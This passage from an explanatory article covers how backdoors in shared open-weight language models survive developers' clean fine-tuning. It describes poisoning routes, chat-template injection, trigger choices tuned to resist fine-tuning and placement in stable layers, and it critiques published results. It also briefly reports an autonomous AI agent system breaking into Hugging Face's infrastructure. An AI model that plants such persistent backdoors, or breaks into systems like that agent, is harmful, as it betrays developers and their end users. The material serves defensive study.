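# Backdoors inherited by fine-tunes of shared open-weight base models

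## What an inherited backdoor is and how one gets into a base model

A backdoor in a language model is hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. On all other input, the model behaves as its users expect. A developer inherits a backdoor by downloading a model that already contains one, training it further, and releasing the result with the backdoor still working. This can happen even if there is nothing wrong with the developer's own data or training.

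A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. People usually get these from a model hub, a public site for uploading and downloading models, the largest of which is Hugging Face. Few organisations can afford to train a capable model from scratch, so most developers start from a published one, called the base model, and what they make from it is called a derivative. Some writers use "base model" only for a model trained just to continue text, but the wider use covers any released model that a developer starts from, including one its publisher has already trained to follow instructions.

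*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) describes how developers build agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser. The developer picks a base model, gathers examples of the task, and fine-tunes the model, which means training it further from the downloaded weights. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example inputs paired with the desired outputs, and each step adjusts the weights to make those outputs likelier. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones likelier. Many developers save money by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. Publishers also use SFT and RL before release, so the base model a developer downloads has often already been through both.

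### One backdoor from release to product

Suppose a publisher releases a general-purpose chat model with a backdoor. The trigger, the input pattern that activates the backdoor, is the phrase "greetings from the north pier". The payload, the behavior that the trigger causes, is a promise of a full refund regardless of the seller's rules. A hotel chain downloads the model and fine-tunes it on 5,000 of its past replies to guests so that it can draft answers to booking emails. The trigger phrase doesn't appear in the emails, and none of the replies promises a refund that the rules forbid. Researchers call training on such data clean fine-tuning. The staff test the new model on held-out emails, like the drafts, and start using it. Months later, someone who knows the phrase includes it in a complaint, and the model drafts a reply promising a full refund.

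Anyone who knew the trigger could measure all this. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. If the model promises a refund in response to 190 of 200 test complaints containing the phrase before the hotel's training, and 120 afterwards, the ASR has dropped from 95% to 60%. The backdoor's persistence is how much of the attack success remains after clean fine-tuning. The false triggering rate is the share of ordinary inputs on which the payload appears anyway. If the model promises an undue refund in response to 4 of 1,000 complaints without the phrase, the rate is 0.4%. A clean model would sometimes make that mistake too, so the figure means little without the same count from a clean model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly.

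The hotel can measure only clean accuracy. It cannot compute an ASR without knowing the phrase, and its staff cannot tell a false trigger from any other bad draft. An attacker therefore has good reason to leave clean accuracy alone. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) built small backdoored models with an ASR near 100% and clean accuracy at its usual level of about 88%, and remarks that an attack that lowered clean accuracy would be of little use because the owner would notice. Clean accuracy can also look normal after fine-tuning, even when the backdoor survives. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input and the payload is a leak of the operator's hidden instructions. Clean fine-tuning on a news-sorting task cut the ASR to about 40%, and the resulting model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for one that started from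 a clean base, a gap too small to make a developer suspicious.

False triggering rates from different papers are not always comparable. *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024) studies triggers split across several turns of a conversation, and counts an activation as false when only one half of the trigger is present. This happened in under 10% of cases on one 7-billion-parameter model. Avoiding false activations is harder for the attacker in this test than on ordinary text, which seldom contains even half of a trigger.

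Boisvert and colleagues define the attacker's aim as a model that follows a malicious policy when the trigger appears in what it observes, and otherwise follows the policy it would have had without the attack. The definition applies to the weights after fine-tuning, which is the hard part for an attacker who can act only before fine-tuning.

### Three ways in

The publisher may plant the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues treat this as a separate threat model, in which the attacker acts as a model provider and releases weights that already link the trigger to the payload. Someone working for the publisher could also do this without the company's approval. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a malicious maintainer among those who could alter a checkpoint (a saved set of weights). A publisher is well placed to plant a backdoor because it controls the training data and the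 weights, and has time to test the backdoor before anyone else sees the model.

An impostor or re-uploader trains a backdoor into someone else's clean model and puts the altered copy on a hub. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* adds two variants, in which the attacker hijacks a publishing account or sits between a mirror site and the user. Re-uploading raises little suspicion because much of it is legitimate. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the original publishers typically release full-precision weights, and volunteers produce the compressed versions that many people run. Users take a high download count as a sign of safety.

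That sign is easy to fake. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release that reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, thinks the numbers were almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked the model had names matching one of two machine-generated patterns. The malware was in a script beside the model, not in the weights, but a backdoored checkpoint could be passed off in the same way.

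An intruder who controlled the hub itself could plant a backdoor without impersonating a trusted publisher. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's production infrastructure in July 2026 and reached internal datasets and credentials. Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI had disclosed its own models' involvement. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models.

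Someone who downloads a re-upload of a public model can confirm that it is a plain copy by comparing its checksum with the original's. Checksums are less useful for a compressed or fine-tuned version, whose weights differ from the original's for legitimate reasons. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that people who download models typically cannot inspect the training data or compare a model with the original, which is too pessimistic for plain copies but closer to the truth for compressed or fine-tuned ones.

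The remaining route is for an outsider to poison the training data of an innocent publisher. Publishers train on text from a very large number of websites. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy domains on the list and replace what the pages contain. Later stages of training can also be poisoned, since they may draw on contributions from many people. The attacker doesn't control the rest of the data and can't test the backdoor until the model is released. The method can still work, at least at small scale. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted in 0.1% of the pretraining data survived the rest of a clean training pipeline.

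In all three cases the attacker's part in the training ends before the developer downloads the model. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes an attacker who implants the backdoor before release and "neither controls nor can predict" the benign fine-tuning rounds that follow. Boisvert and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker may not know the later data and training schedule, which may vary between adopters. Their paper also covers attackers who add poisoned examples to the developer's own fine-tuning data or plant them on web pages where the developer collects data. The developer does not inherit those backdoors, because they enter during fine-tuning.

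The attacker does need to know something about the finished product. A payload that calls a tool the product lacks only produces an error, so Boisvert and colleagues assume the attacker knows which actions the product accepts. The trigger also has to reach the model. An attacker without access to the running system must deliver it from outside, by writing in as a customer or by putting it on a web page they own that the agent will visit.

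The backdoor may not survive fine-tuning, which changes the weights that carry it. But NIST notes that researchers have identified attacks in which the backdoor persists through users' own fine-tuning and through additional safety training.

### Weights, loading-time code and chat templates

A model download usually contains more than weights, and an attacker can hide malicious content in the other parts. These attacks need to be treated separately from backdoors in the weights because the defences are very different.

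Malicious code can run when a developer opens the model file. For years, people who used PyTorch, the common software library for training models, usually saved weights in a Python format called pickle. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a pickle file is a list of instructions that the computer carries out while reading it, and these can include any code the file's maker chooses. Hugging Face scans uploads for suspicious imports but warns that the scan is not foolproof. Some publishers also ship code that defines the model's architecture, which the user has to run as well. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, found that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face require this. They also cite a count of more than 45,000 repositories containing such code across five platforms,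 none of which isolates it from the rest of the user's machine.

The safetensors format avoids the pickle problem. A safetensors file holds only a short header and raw numbers, so loading one cannot run arbitrary code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit found no critical flaw that would allow this. But a backdoor in the weights is also made of raw numbers, so the format stores it like any other weights. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, says that safetensors mitigates attacks at loading time but does not address malicious behaviour in the model. A developer who accepts only safetensors files protects the computer that loads the model, but can still inherit a backdoor in its weights.

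A backdoor can also be in the chat template. A chat model needs each conversation in a fixed layout, with markers that show who is speaking, and the template is a small program that produces this layout every time someone uses the model. Fogel and colleagues left the weights unchanged but altered templates so that a trigger phrase in the user's message made the program insert a hidden instruction above the operator's own. Across eighteen models, the trigger cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable change on ordinary input. The hub's automated scans did not detect the altered files.

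From the outside, a product with a backdoor in its template looks just like one with a backdoor in its weights. Fine-tuning can affect a backdoor in the weights but not one in the template, because training does not change the template. A template backdoor stays at full strength unless the developer restores the original publisher's version, which removes it. Backdoored weights can be replaced this way only if a clean copy exists, and none does when the publisher planted the backdoor or trained on poisoned data.

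### Why a low success rate can still matter

Clean fine-tuning often weakens a backdoor without removing it, and an attack success rate (ASR) of a few per cent can still be enough for an attacker who gets many tries. If each encounter with the trigger succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.07, that chance is about 0.52 after ten encounters and about 0.90 after 32. With *p* = 0.01, it is only 0.28 after 32 encounters, and the attacker needs about 230 to reach 0.90.

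*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* scores its attacks on this basis, giving the model 32 tries at each prompt and counting the attack as a success if the payload, a harmful command, appears in any of them. The justification is that the trigger reaches a deployed agent over many turns and users, while the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for a payload such as running a command or sending out a password, where one success may do all the damage. It fits the hotel case less well, because a backdoor that produces a refund one time in fourteen costs the chain about a fourteenth as much as one that always works.

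The 0.90 figure assumes that attempts are independent, which favors the attacker. If the trigger instead always works on 7% of prompts and never on the others, repeating a single prompt 32 times succeeds 7% of the time, the same as trying it once. Real models probably fall somewhere between, with some prompts more susceptible than others, and any such variation lowers the chance below 0.90. An attacker can recover some of that loss by varying the wording or targeting many different products.

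Repetition helps the defender much less. If the hotel ran another hundred thousand test emails without the trigger phrase, it would learn more about the false triggering rate but nothing about the attack success rate (ASR).

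## Why training on clean data can leave a backdoor in place

The hotel's 5,000 clean replies include no response to the trigger, "greetings from the north pier", so the model never makes an error on that phrase that training could correct. The model can fit those replies equally well with or without the backdoor, and if it does, training does not favour removing it.

Clean fine-tuning can still weaken a backdoor, because the weights that produce the payload also help produce ordinary replies. When training adjusts these weights to improve the replies, it also raises or lowers the payload's probability. For a single training step, a short calculation shows the direction of the change.

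### The effect of one training step

A loss measures how far a model's outputs are from the ones someone wants. The backdoor loss is −ln *p*, averaged over triggered inputs, where *p* is the probability the model gives the payload. It is zero when the payload is certain and grows as the payload becomes less likely. The clean loss is the same quantity for the developer's examples. The developer's training lowers the clean loss without taking the backdoor loss into account.

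Each loss has a gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Write B(θ) for the backdoor loss at weights θ, b for its gradient, and c for the gradient of the clean loss. If the weights change by a small amount δ, the backdoor loss changes by about b · δ, the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A step of gradient descent subtracts η times the clean gradient from the weights, where η is the step size, so δ = −ηc and

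B(θ − ηc) = B(θ) − η(b · c) + a remainder of order η².

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used this expansion to explain why fine-tuning overwrites some backdoors and not others. If the inner product is negative, a training step that helps the developer's task also raises the backdoor loss. If it is positive, the step lowers that loss and makes the payload more likely, even though the developer has never seen the trigger.

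For example, a backdoor loss of 0.10 corresponds to a payload probability of 0.905. With a step size of 0.01, an inner product of −5 raises the loss by 0.05 to 0.15, which lowers the probability to 0.861. An inner product of +5 lowers the loss to 0.05, which raises the probability to 0.951.

A backdoor and a clean task often compete, so the inner product of their gradients can be negative even when the tasks seem unrelated, like giving refunds for a secret phrase and booking emails. Two random directions in a space of seven billion dimensions would be almost exactly perpendicular, but these gradients are not random. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in coding agents whose trigger is a comment in the code and whose payload is a command that uploads a file of passwords. Clean examples train the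 agent to issue ordinary commands in nearly the same situations, so it is unsurprising that the inner product was negative in all three models just after the backdoor was planted.

### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues distinguish two properties of the released model that should affect whether the backdoor survives. Gradient compatibility is (b · c)/‖b‖, the component of the clean gradient c along the backdoor gradient b, where ‖b‖ is the length of b. It is positive when clean training initially reinforces the backdoor. Backdoor strength is −ln(B + ε), where the tiny constant ε keeps the logarithm finite.

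The logarithm matters because backdoors that look identical in a test can differ greatly in strength. The loss of 0.10 in the example above is a strength of about 2.3 and a payload probability of 0.905. The 7-billion-parameter model of Zhan and colleagues had a strength of 10.9 before any extra treatment, which is a loss of roughly 0.00002 and a payload probability of 0.99998. If each model always outputs its most likely next token, both produce the payload every time, and the ASR is 100% for both.

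A language model gives each possible token a raw score and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities. If the payload is one token and its score leads the combined alternatives by *m*, its loss is ln(1 + e^−*m*). For a large lead, this is close to e^−*m*, so the backdoor's strength is close to *m*. Clean fine-tuning has to remove nearly the whole lead before the output changes. The backdoor gradient shrinks along with the loss, so the loss is almost flat around a strong backdoor, and a single step of clean fine-tuning hardly affects it.

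To test the two factors, Zhan and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter to raise strength and another to raise compatibility, then added both to one backdoored model in different proportions to make many variants. They put every variant through the same clean SFT at least twice. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, ASR after this training was 23% for the weakest and up to 95% for the strongest. In two groups of variants with nearly equal strength, ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point.

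The evidence for strength is therefore cleaner than the evidence for compatibility, but neither sweep completely isolates its factor, because both properties depend on the same weights. The ASR levels are also probably higher than a real attacker would achieve. Zhan and colleagues ran the sweeps on an early split of their data, in which several hundred of the attacker's clean examples also appeared in the developer's training set, and they measured compatibility on the developer's own data, which a real attacker would not have. An untreated backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model kept 40% ASR on that split and 20% when they later separated the data strictly.

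### The P-Trojan bound

An attacker can also try to choose a trigger whose gradient points in a similar direction to that of a clean task. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* does this with P-Trojan, which searches for trigger tokens that maximise the cosine similarity between the two gradients. Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by both lengths, and it runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

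The paper supports the method with a bound on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes the weights by δ, and the length of that change is at most Δ, then

B(θ + δ) ≤ B(θ) + (β/2)Δ² − υGΔ × (cosine similarity).

Here G is an upper limit on gradient length, υ is a positive constant that converts gradients at the model's last layer into gradients of the weights, and β limits how sharply the loss can bend. The middle term is the most that curvature can add, and the last term is the first-order effect from the previous derivation.

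With made-up constants, if β/2 and υG both equal 1 and the cosine is 0.6, the change in the backdoor loss is at most Δ² − 0.6Δ. For Δ = 0.3 this limit is −0.09, so the backdoor must get stronger. For Δ = 0.6 it is zero. For Δ = 2 it is +2.8, so the payload's probability could fall by a factor of about 16. Even with a cosine of 1, the bound rules out a rise in the loss only up to Δ = 1. The paper's remark that perfect alignment keeps the backdoor loss from rising therefore holds only when the total change is small.

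Several of the assumptions look doubtful for a real model:

- The proof treats the whole of fine-tuning as one straight move along the clean gradient at the released weights. Real training takes thousands of steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.
- P-Trojan measures alignment at the vectors that the last layer produces, and the proof carries this over to the weights with the single constant υ. Triggered and clean prompts pass through the network differently, so gradients that agree at the last layer can disagree in the weights.
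- The last step of the proof replaces the gradients' actual lengths with their upper limit G. When the cosine is positive, this overstates the protection. The error is worst for a strong backdoor, whose gradient is close to zero.
- The paper states a limit on the slope of the loss, but the curvature term needs a limit on how fast the slope changes.

So the inequality does not follow as written, and is better read as a reason to try alignment than as a guarantee. The paper's measurements give the idea some support. After clean fine-tuning on film reviews, an ordinary trigger with a cosine of 0.20 fell from 100% to 70% ASR, while an optimised trigger with a cosine of 0.60 stayed at 100%. However, this compares only two triggers, and the ordinary one weakened even though its cosine was positive, which the first-order formula associates with reinforcement.

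The corollary also assumes that fine-tuning doesn't make the model worse at the clean task the attacker used for alignment. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a backdoored model on mathematics and coding alone, and its accuracy at judging film reviews dropped to 81% and the ASR to 67%. When they mixed clean film reviews into the same training, accuracy recovered to about 88% and the ASR to 100%. A developer who tries to preserve a model's old abilities may therefore also preserve an aligned backdoor.

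### Weights that fine-tuning barely moves

The inner product b · c is a sum over weights, and a weight adds nothing to it if the clean gradient for that weight is zero. A backdoor that depends mainly on such weights can survive even if the two tasks are not aligned at all.

The simplest case is a backdoor triggered by a rare word. A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary and looks it up whenever the token occurs in the input. If a token never occurs in the fine-tuning data, training barely changes its embedding. (In some models the same table also produces the output scores, so every embedding receives a small gradient at each step.) Kurita and colleagues chose uncommon strings such as "cf" and "bb" as triggers for this reason. They also gave the triggers an embedding averaged from those of words typical of the class they wanted the model to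 output, such as positive words in film reviews. The backdoor then relied on the model's normal handling of positive words, which fine-tuning on film reviews tends to preserve.

They expected a common word to fail as a trigger, because it would set off the payload on unrelated text and fine-tuning would overwrite it. A phrase made of common words falls between a common word and a rare one. "Greetings", "north" and "pier" could all occur in the hotel's emails, so their embeddings would move a little during training. The link between the full phrase and the refund would have to be in later layers that combine the words. Those layers also matter for a rare trigger, because fine-tuning can change how the rest of the network responds to the trigger's embedding even if the embedding itself stays as the attacker set it.

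A backdoor may be more likely to survive fine-tuning if it is in a model's early layers. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an older language model that developers often fine-tuned to classify text. They found that fine-tuning mostly changed the late layers and had little effect on the early ones, which handle more general features of the text. Ordinary poisoning trains the backdoor through the model's final output, which places much of it in the late layers. Li and colleagues instead trained it at every layer. When they used each layer's output to classify text after fine-tuning, they found that the backdoor had faded only in the late layers.

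The difference was clearest when the developer trained with large steps. At five times the step size used to plant the backdoors, a single trigger word flipped 56.5% of the short film reviews in the layerwise model, which had its backdoor placed in the early layers. The figure was 12% for ordinary poisoning and 18% for the inner-product method of Kurita and colleagues. A clean model got 8.9% of the same reviews wrong. But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same layerwise model on much longer reviews, one trigger word flipped only 15%, because it was a tiny part of the input.

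A similar pattern appears in models that control robots, where backdoors survived better in the parts that fine-tuning changed least. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, compared such models before and after fine-tuning. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that output movements and read the robot's own position. The researchers then planted the same kind of backdoor in different parts and fine-tuned on clean data. The average attack success rate (ASR), which they calculate from how far the trigger reduces the robot's success at its task, was 95.3% for a backdoor in the stable parts, 42.2% for one spread over the whole model, and 10.8% for one in the parts that changed most.

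The 42.2% is informative because the backdoor could have used that model's stable parts too. Unrestricted training presumably made the payload depend partly on the fast-changing parts, and fine-tuning broke that portion. Zhou and colleagues had an advantage because they picked the stable parts using the same task families on which they later tested survival. An attacker who guessed wrongly about the developer's training might pick worse parts, although parts that differ by a factor of 100 should be hard to confuse.

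Training a LoRA adapter leaves the downloaded weights unchanged, so anyone who removes the adapter gets the original model back, including its backdoor. While the adapter is attached, it can still weaken the backdoor, because the added weights also change the model's output on triggered inputs. In the formula, freezing weights removes their entries from the inner product but does not determine the sign of the remaining sum.

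The P-Trojan paper tested partial freezing, in which the developer trains some of the original weights and fixes the rest. After training on mathematics and coding, the backdoor's attack success rate was 100% with partial freezing and 67% when all the weights could change. The partly frozen model solved only 9.8% of the coding problems, compared with 45.8% for the fully trained model, so some of the backdoor's survival may reflect how little of the coding task the model learned.

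### A network that gradient descent cannot change

The arguments so far give reasons why a backdoor may survive training on clean data, but they don't prove that it will. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove a much stronger result for a simplified kind of network in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They call a network persistent for a given loss if the gradient of that loss at its current weights is exactly zero, so gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged. They prove that anyone can convert any network of this kind, backdoored or not, into one that computes the same function and is persistent for every loss. The new network has one extra layer and is larger only by a constant factor.

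The construction places three copies of the network side by side and outputs the majority vote of their answers. Changing a weight inside one copy can flip only that copy's vote, and the other two copies still agree, so the output stays the same. Slightly changing one of the voting unit's weights doesn't alter the output either. The unit adds three votes of 0 or 1 and checks whether the total reaches 1.5. Since the copies always agree, the total is 0 or 3, and any threshold between those values gives the same answer. A small enough change to any single weight leaves the output the same on every input, so every entry of the gradient is zero, whatever the training data or the loss.

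The proof depends on units that output exactly 0 or 1. Modern language models use smooth functions because gradient descent needs a slope. If three smooth copies averaged their scores instead of voting, each weight would keep a third of its effect on the output and training would proceed. Even a single network of 0-or-1 units has a zero gradient almost everywhere. The three copies add protection at the points where a tiny change in one weight would flip a unit.

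The theorem's result is also too strong to describe a successful attack on a developer, because a persistent network keeps its backdoor but cannot learn the developer's task. The hotel would see its training loss stay flat throughout and would probably discard the model.

In the same paper, Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor triggered by a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. The attacker adds a signature checker that runs beside the ordinary network and takes over the output when the input carries a valid signature. Clean data never contain a valid signature, so the checker's last unit stays off. If that unit is a threshold or a ReLU (a unit that outputs zero for any negative input), no gradient passes through it, and the ordinary network can learn the new task while the checker remains intact.

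Goldwasser and colleagues give this as an intuition, not a separate theorem, and it also depends on conditions that a language model may not meet. The checker must read the input through weights that fine-tuning does not change, but parts of a language model normally share embeddings and intermediate layers. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all the trained weights a little at each step, including those with zero gradient. In the paper's other constructions, even someone with all the weights cannot efficiently find the backdoor, but the paper leaves open how far those backdoors can be made to persist under gradient descent.

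Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot install a trigger of this cryptographic kind through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training on labelled examples teaches the model which inputs count as triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and recover the rule. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples is therefore also too hard to plant with them. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, both the attacker and the defender could learn a rule based on one secret position, but neither did better than chance with a cryptographically hard rule.

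A publisher or re-uploader might try to build a signature checker into a model by editing its weights directly, which an outsider who can only poison the training data cannot do. Kaneko's result is not evidence against the survival of ordinary backdoors, because a trigger that is easy to learn can still be hard to erase.

### From one step to thousands

The first-order formula describes the start of fine-tuning. Over a full run, the change in the backdoor loss is the sum of −η(b · c) over all the steps, plus the remainders, with both gradients recomputed at each step. At release the attacker can estimate only the first term of that sum, and in the worked example, extrapolating from it soon fails. If the inner product stayed at +5, the backdoor loss would reach zero after two steps and become negative on the third, which is impossible. If it stayed at −5 for 3,000 steps, the loss would reach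 150, and the payload would practically never appear again. The gradients actually change as the weights do, and Zhan and colleagues saw the ASR fluctuate during SFT instead of falling steadily.

Developers commonly use the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, and this can reverse the effect of clean data on a backdoor. Suppose there are two weights, with a backdoor gradient of (1, 2) and a clean gradient of (−3, 1). The inner product is −1, so plain gradient descent on the clean data weakens the backdoor. If the optimiser scales both entries of the clean gradient to size 1, that gradient becomes (−1, 1), the inner product becomes +1, and the same data strengthen the backdoor.

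A backdoor can therefore fade even if its compatibility at release is positive. Zhan and colleagues removed the part of their attack that builds strength and obtained a model with a compatibility of +0.006, measured on the attacker's clean data. The formula predicts mild reinforcement, but only 5% ASR remained after SFT. Strength and compatibility also don't give a scale that works across models. After the full attack, their 30-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 7-billion one on both, yet it kept 37% ASR after SFT, while the smaller model kept 74%.

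The choice of data can matter more than the number of training steps. When Zhan and colleagues doubled the length of clean SFT on the same examples, the ASR of the untreated backdoor fell only from 20% to 17%, whereas further training on examples the model had not seen reduced it to 2%. Based on the formula, this may be because the clean gradient is near zero once a model fits its training examples closely, so the backdoor stops changing. Unfamiliar examples produce large gradients again. But the new examples also recorded failed attempts at the coding tasks, while the old ones recorded successes, so novelty may not fully explain the difference.

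## Experiments with supervised fine-tuning on clean data

Researchers measure persistence by planting a backdoor, fine-tuning the model on clean examples as a developer would, and counting how often the trigger still works. The results range from no loss to complete erasure. Much of the variation depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor and what data the developer trained on, so a survival rate is hard to interpret without knowing both.

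### Classifiers, 2017 to 2021

In an early test reported in *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to recognise US street signs but to read a stop sign as a speed limit when it carried a particular sticker. They also retrained a backdoored sign network to classify Swedish signs. The new classifier did well on ordinary images, but the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average. This drop does not show whether the attacker could choose which wrong answer the new classifier gave.

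In the latent backdoor attack described in *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019), the attacker guesses a class that developers will want to add later, such as one person's face, and collects images of it. They retrain a published model to recognise the class and link the trigger to it, then alter the final layer so that the class is no longer a possible output. Testers therefore cannot produce the payload in the released model. A developer who later adds the class using clean images unknowingly completes the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues point out that the attack assumes the developer leaves part of the downloaded network unchanged during fine-tuning.

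Kurita and colleagues dropped that assumption and fine-tuned every weight of BERT on sentiment classification of film reviews, toxic comment detection and spam filtering. The backdoor made the model output the harmless label, so a triggered negative review was classified as positive and triggered spam passed the filter. The attacker had either the developer's own dataset or only a proxy, a public dataset for the same task from a different source. They compared the inner-product penalty described earlier, with and without the replaced trigger embeddings, against naive poisoning, which trains the model on triggered examples with the wrong label.

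The best-known comparison of naive poisoning with poisoning that uses the inner-product penalty involved film reviews. The developer fine-tuned on short reviews, while the attacker had only longer ones from the website IMDb. After clean fine-tuning, the trigger made the naively poisoned model label 14.5% of negative reviews as positive, compared with 99.8% for the model trained with the penalty. A clean model mislabeled 4.2% of the same triggered reviews.

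However, naive poisoning also scored 100% when the attacker used Yelp or Amazon reviews as the proxy. The naive IMDb model had 83.1% clean accuracy, against 92.9% for a clean model, so a developer would probably have rejected it anyway. The 14.5% result is better evidence that a poor proxy can ruin a naive attack than that naive attacks usually fail.

Results varied more on the other tasks. With proxy data, naive poisoning flipped 74% to 80% of toxic comments, and the full method, which replaces embeddings, flipped 97% to 100%. Spam emails were much harder to flip. When the attacker had the developer's data, the full method flipped 58% of them, and the inner-product penalty alone flipped 0.4%, the same as a clean model. Naive poisoning flipped 97% but badly degraded the filter's performance, which would have exposed the attack. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the signs of spam in these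 emails are too strong for a trigger to outweigh easily. The emails were also long, averaging 328 words, although the attacker inserted 30 trigger words into each.

Ordinary training choices also made a large difference. When Kurita and colleagues multiplied the step size by 2.5 and used smaller batches, the full method flipped only 50% to 63% of film reviews, and naive poisoning flipped 10% to 40%. These changes lowered a clean model's accuracy by two points. Most of the effect came from the step size, since smaller batches alone left the full method at 99.7%. Large steps had the same effect in the layerwise poisoning experiments described earlier.

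All of these attackers had to guess the developer's task. Two attacks from 2021, POR and NeuBA, avoid this by training the model to turn any triggered input into one fixed internal vector. Any classifier a developer later puts on top receives that vector for every triggered input, so it tends to give them all the same label. The attacker doesn't know in advance which label that will be, but can find out by trying the trigger on the finished product.

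In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-ran both attacks on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They fine-tuned the poisoned models to classify film reviews or news, using either LoRA or small extra layers added to the network. The attack success rate (ASR) afterwards was 100% in seven of the eight combinations of attack, task and method, and 99.7% in the other. Both methods freeze the downloaded weights, which favours the attacker.

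### Generative models trained on the attacker's own task

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tests P-Trojan, the attack that picks trigger tokens by gradient alignment, on three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trigger makes the model write "sorry, I cannot answer that" instead of judging a film review, whereas a classifier can only be made to give a wrong label. In the first round of clean training, the developer uses correctly labelled reviews from the same dataset the attacker used to plant the backdoor.

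The ASRs compared earlier, 70% for a naive backdoor and 100% for P-Trojan, come from the smallest model, where the naive attack did best after clean training. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the naive backdoor's ASR fell from 87% before clean training to 4% after it. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was only 46% before release and fell to 0% after clean training. P-Trojan stayed at 100% on both models.

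Part of P-Trojan's advantage could come from searching for good trigger tokens, since the naive attack uses arbitrary rare ones. To check this, the paper tests an attack that also searches for tokens but picks the ones that are easiest to plant, ignoring alignment. This attack's success rate started at 100% on all three models and ended at 91%, 77% and 4%, from the smallest model to the largest. Alignment therefore seems to help beyond the search, and by far the most on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

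The paper calls this first round the worst case for the attacker, because the clean data directly cover the task under attack. That is true for the naive backdoor, but P-Trojan's trigger was chosen so that training on exactly this task would preserve the backdoor, so the round is close to the best case for P-Trojan. The test sets also look small. Every ASR in the paper is a whole percentage, which would be consistent with about 100 prompts per measurement. With that many prompts, a true rate of 97% would be measured as 100% about one time in twenty.

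Experiments on robot-control models showed a similar contrast. Zhou and colleagues tested INFUSE, their method of planting backdoors in a model's most stable parts. They planted the backdoor using 90 simulated tasks, with an everyday object in the robot's view, such as a blue mug, as the trigger. They then fine-tuned on clean demonstrations of four other groups of tasks from the same benchmark. After fine-tuning, INFUSE's average ASR was 95.3%, compared with 31.7% for BadVLA, an older attack on such models, and 7.8% for naive poisoning.

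The ASR in these tests combines the harm done by the trigger with the model's ordinary performance:

ASR = (1 − *t*/*t*₀) × (*u*/*u*₀)

Here *t* and *u* are the backdoored model's task success rates with and without the trigger, *t*₀ and *u*₀ are the same rates for a clean model, and the result is capped at 100%. In one group of tasks, the INFUSE model succeeded 95.6% of the time without the mug and 2.0% with it, while a clean model succeeded 96.9% and 96.2% of the time, which gives an ASR of 96.6%. The formula counts a robot that fumbles the same as one that carries out the attacker's chosen movement, so a high ASR shows that the trigger disrupts the task but not that the attacker can control the robot.

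On a second robot-control model, INFUSE kept 85.9% and BadVLA 45.2%. On a real robot arm, the figures were 79.8% and 36.6%, but even a clean model succeeded in only 29.3% of the real tasks, so both results depend on few successes. BadVLA is also a weak baseline here because, according to Zhou and colleagues, it assumes an attacker who can influence the developer's fine-tuning, which these tests did not allow.

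### Training on an unrelated task

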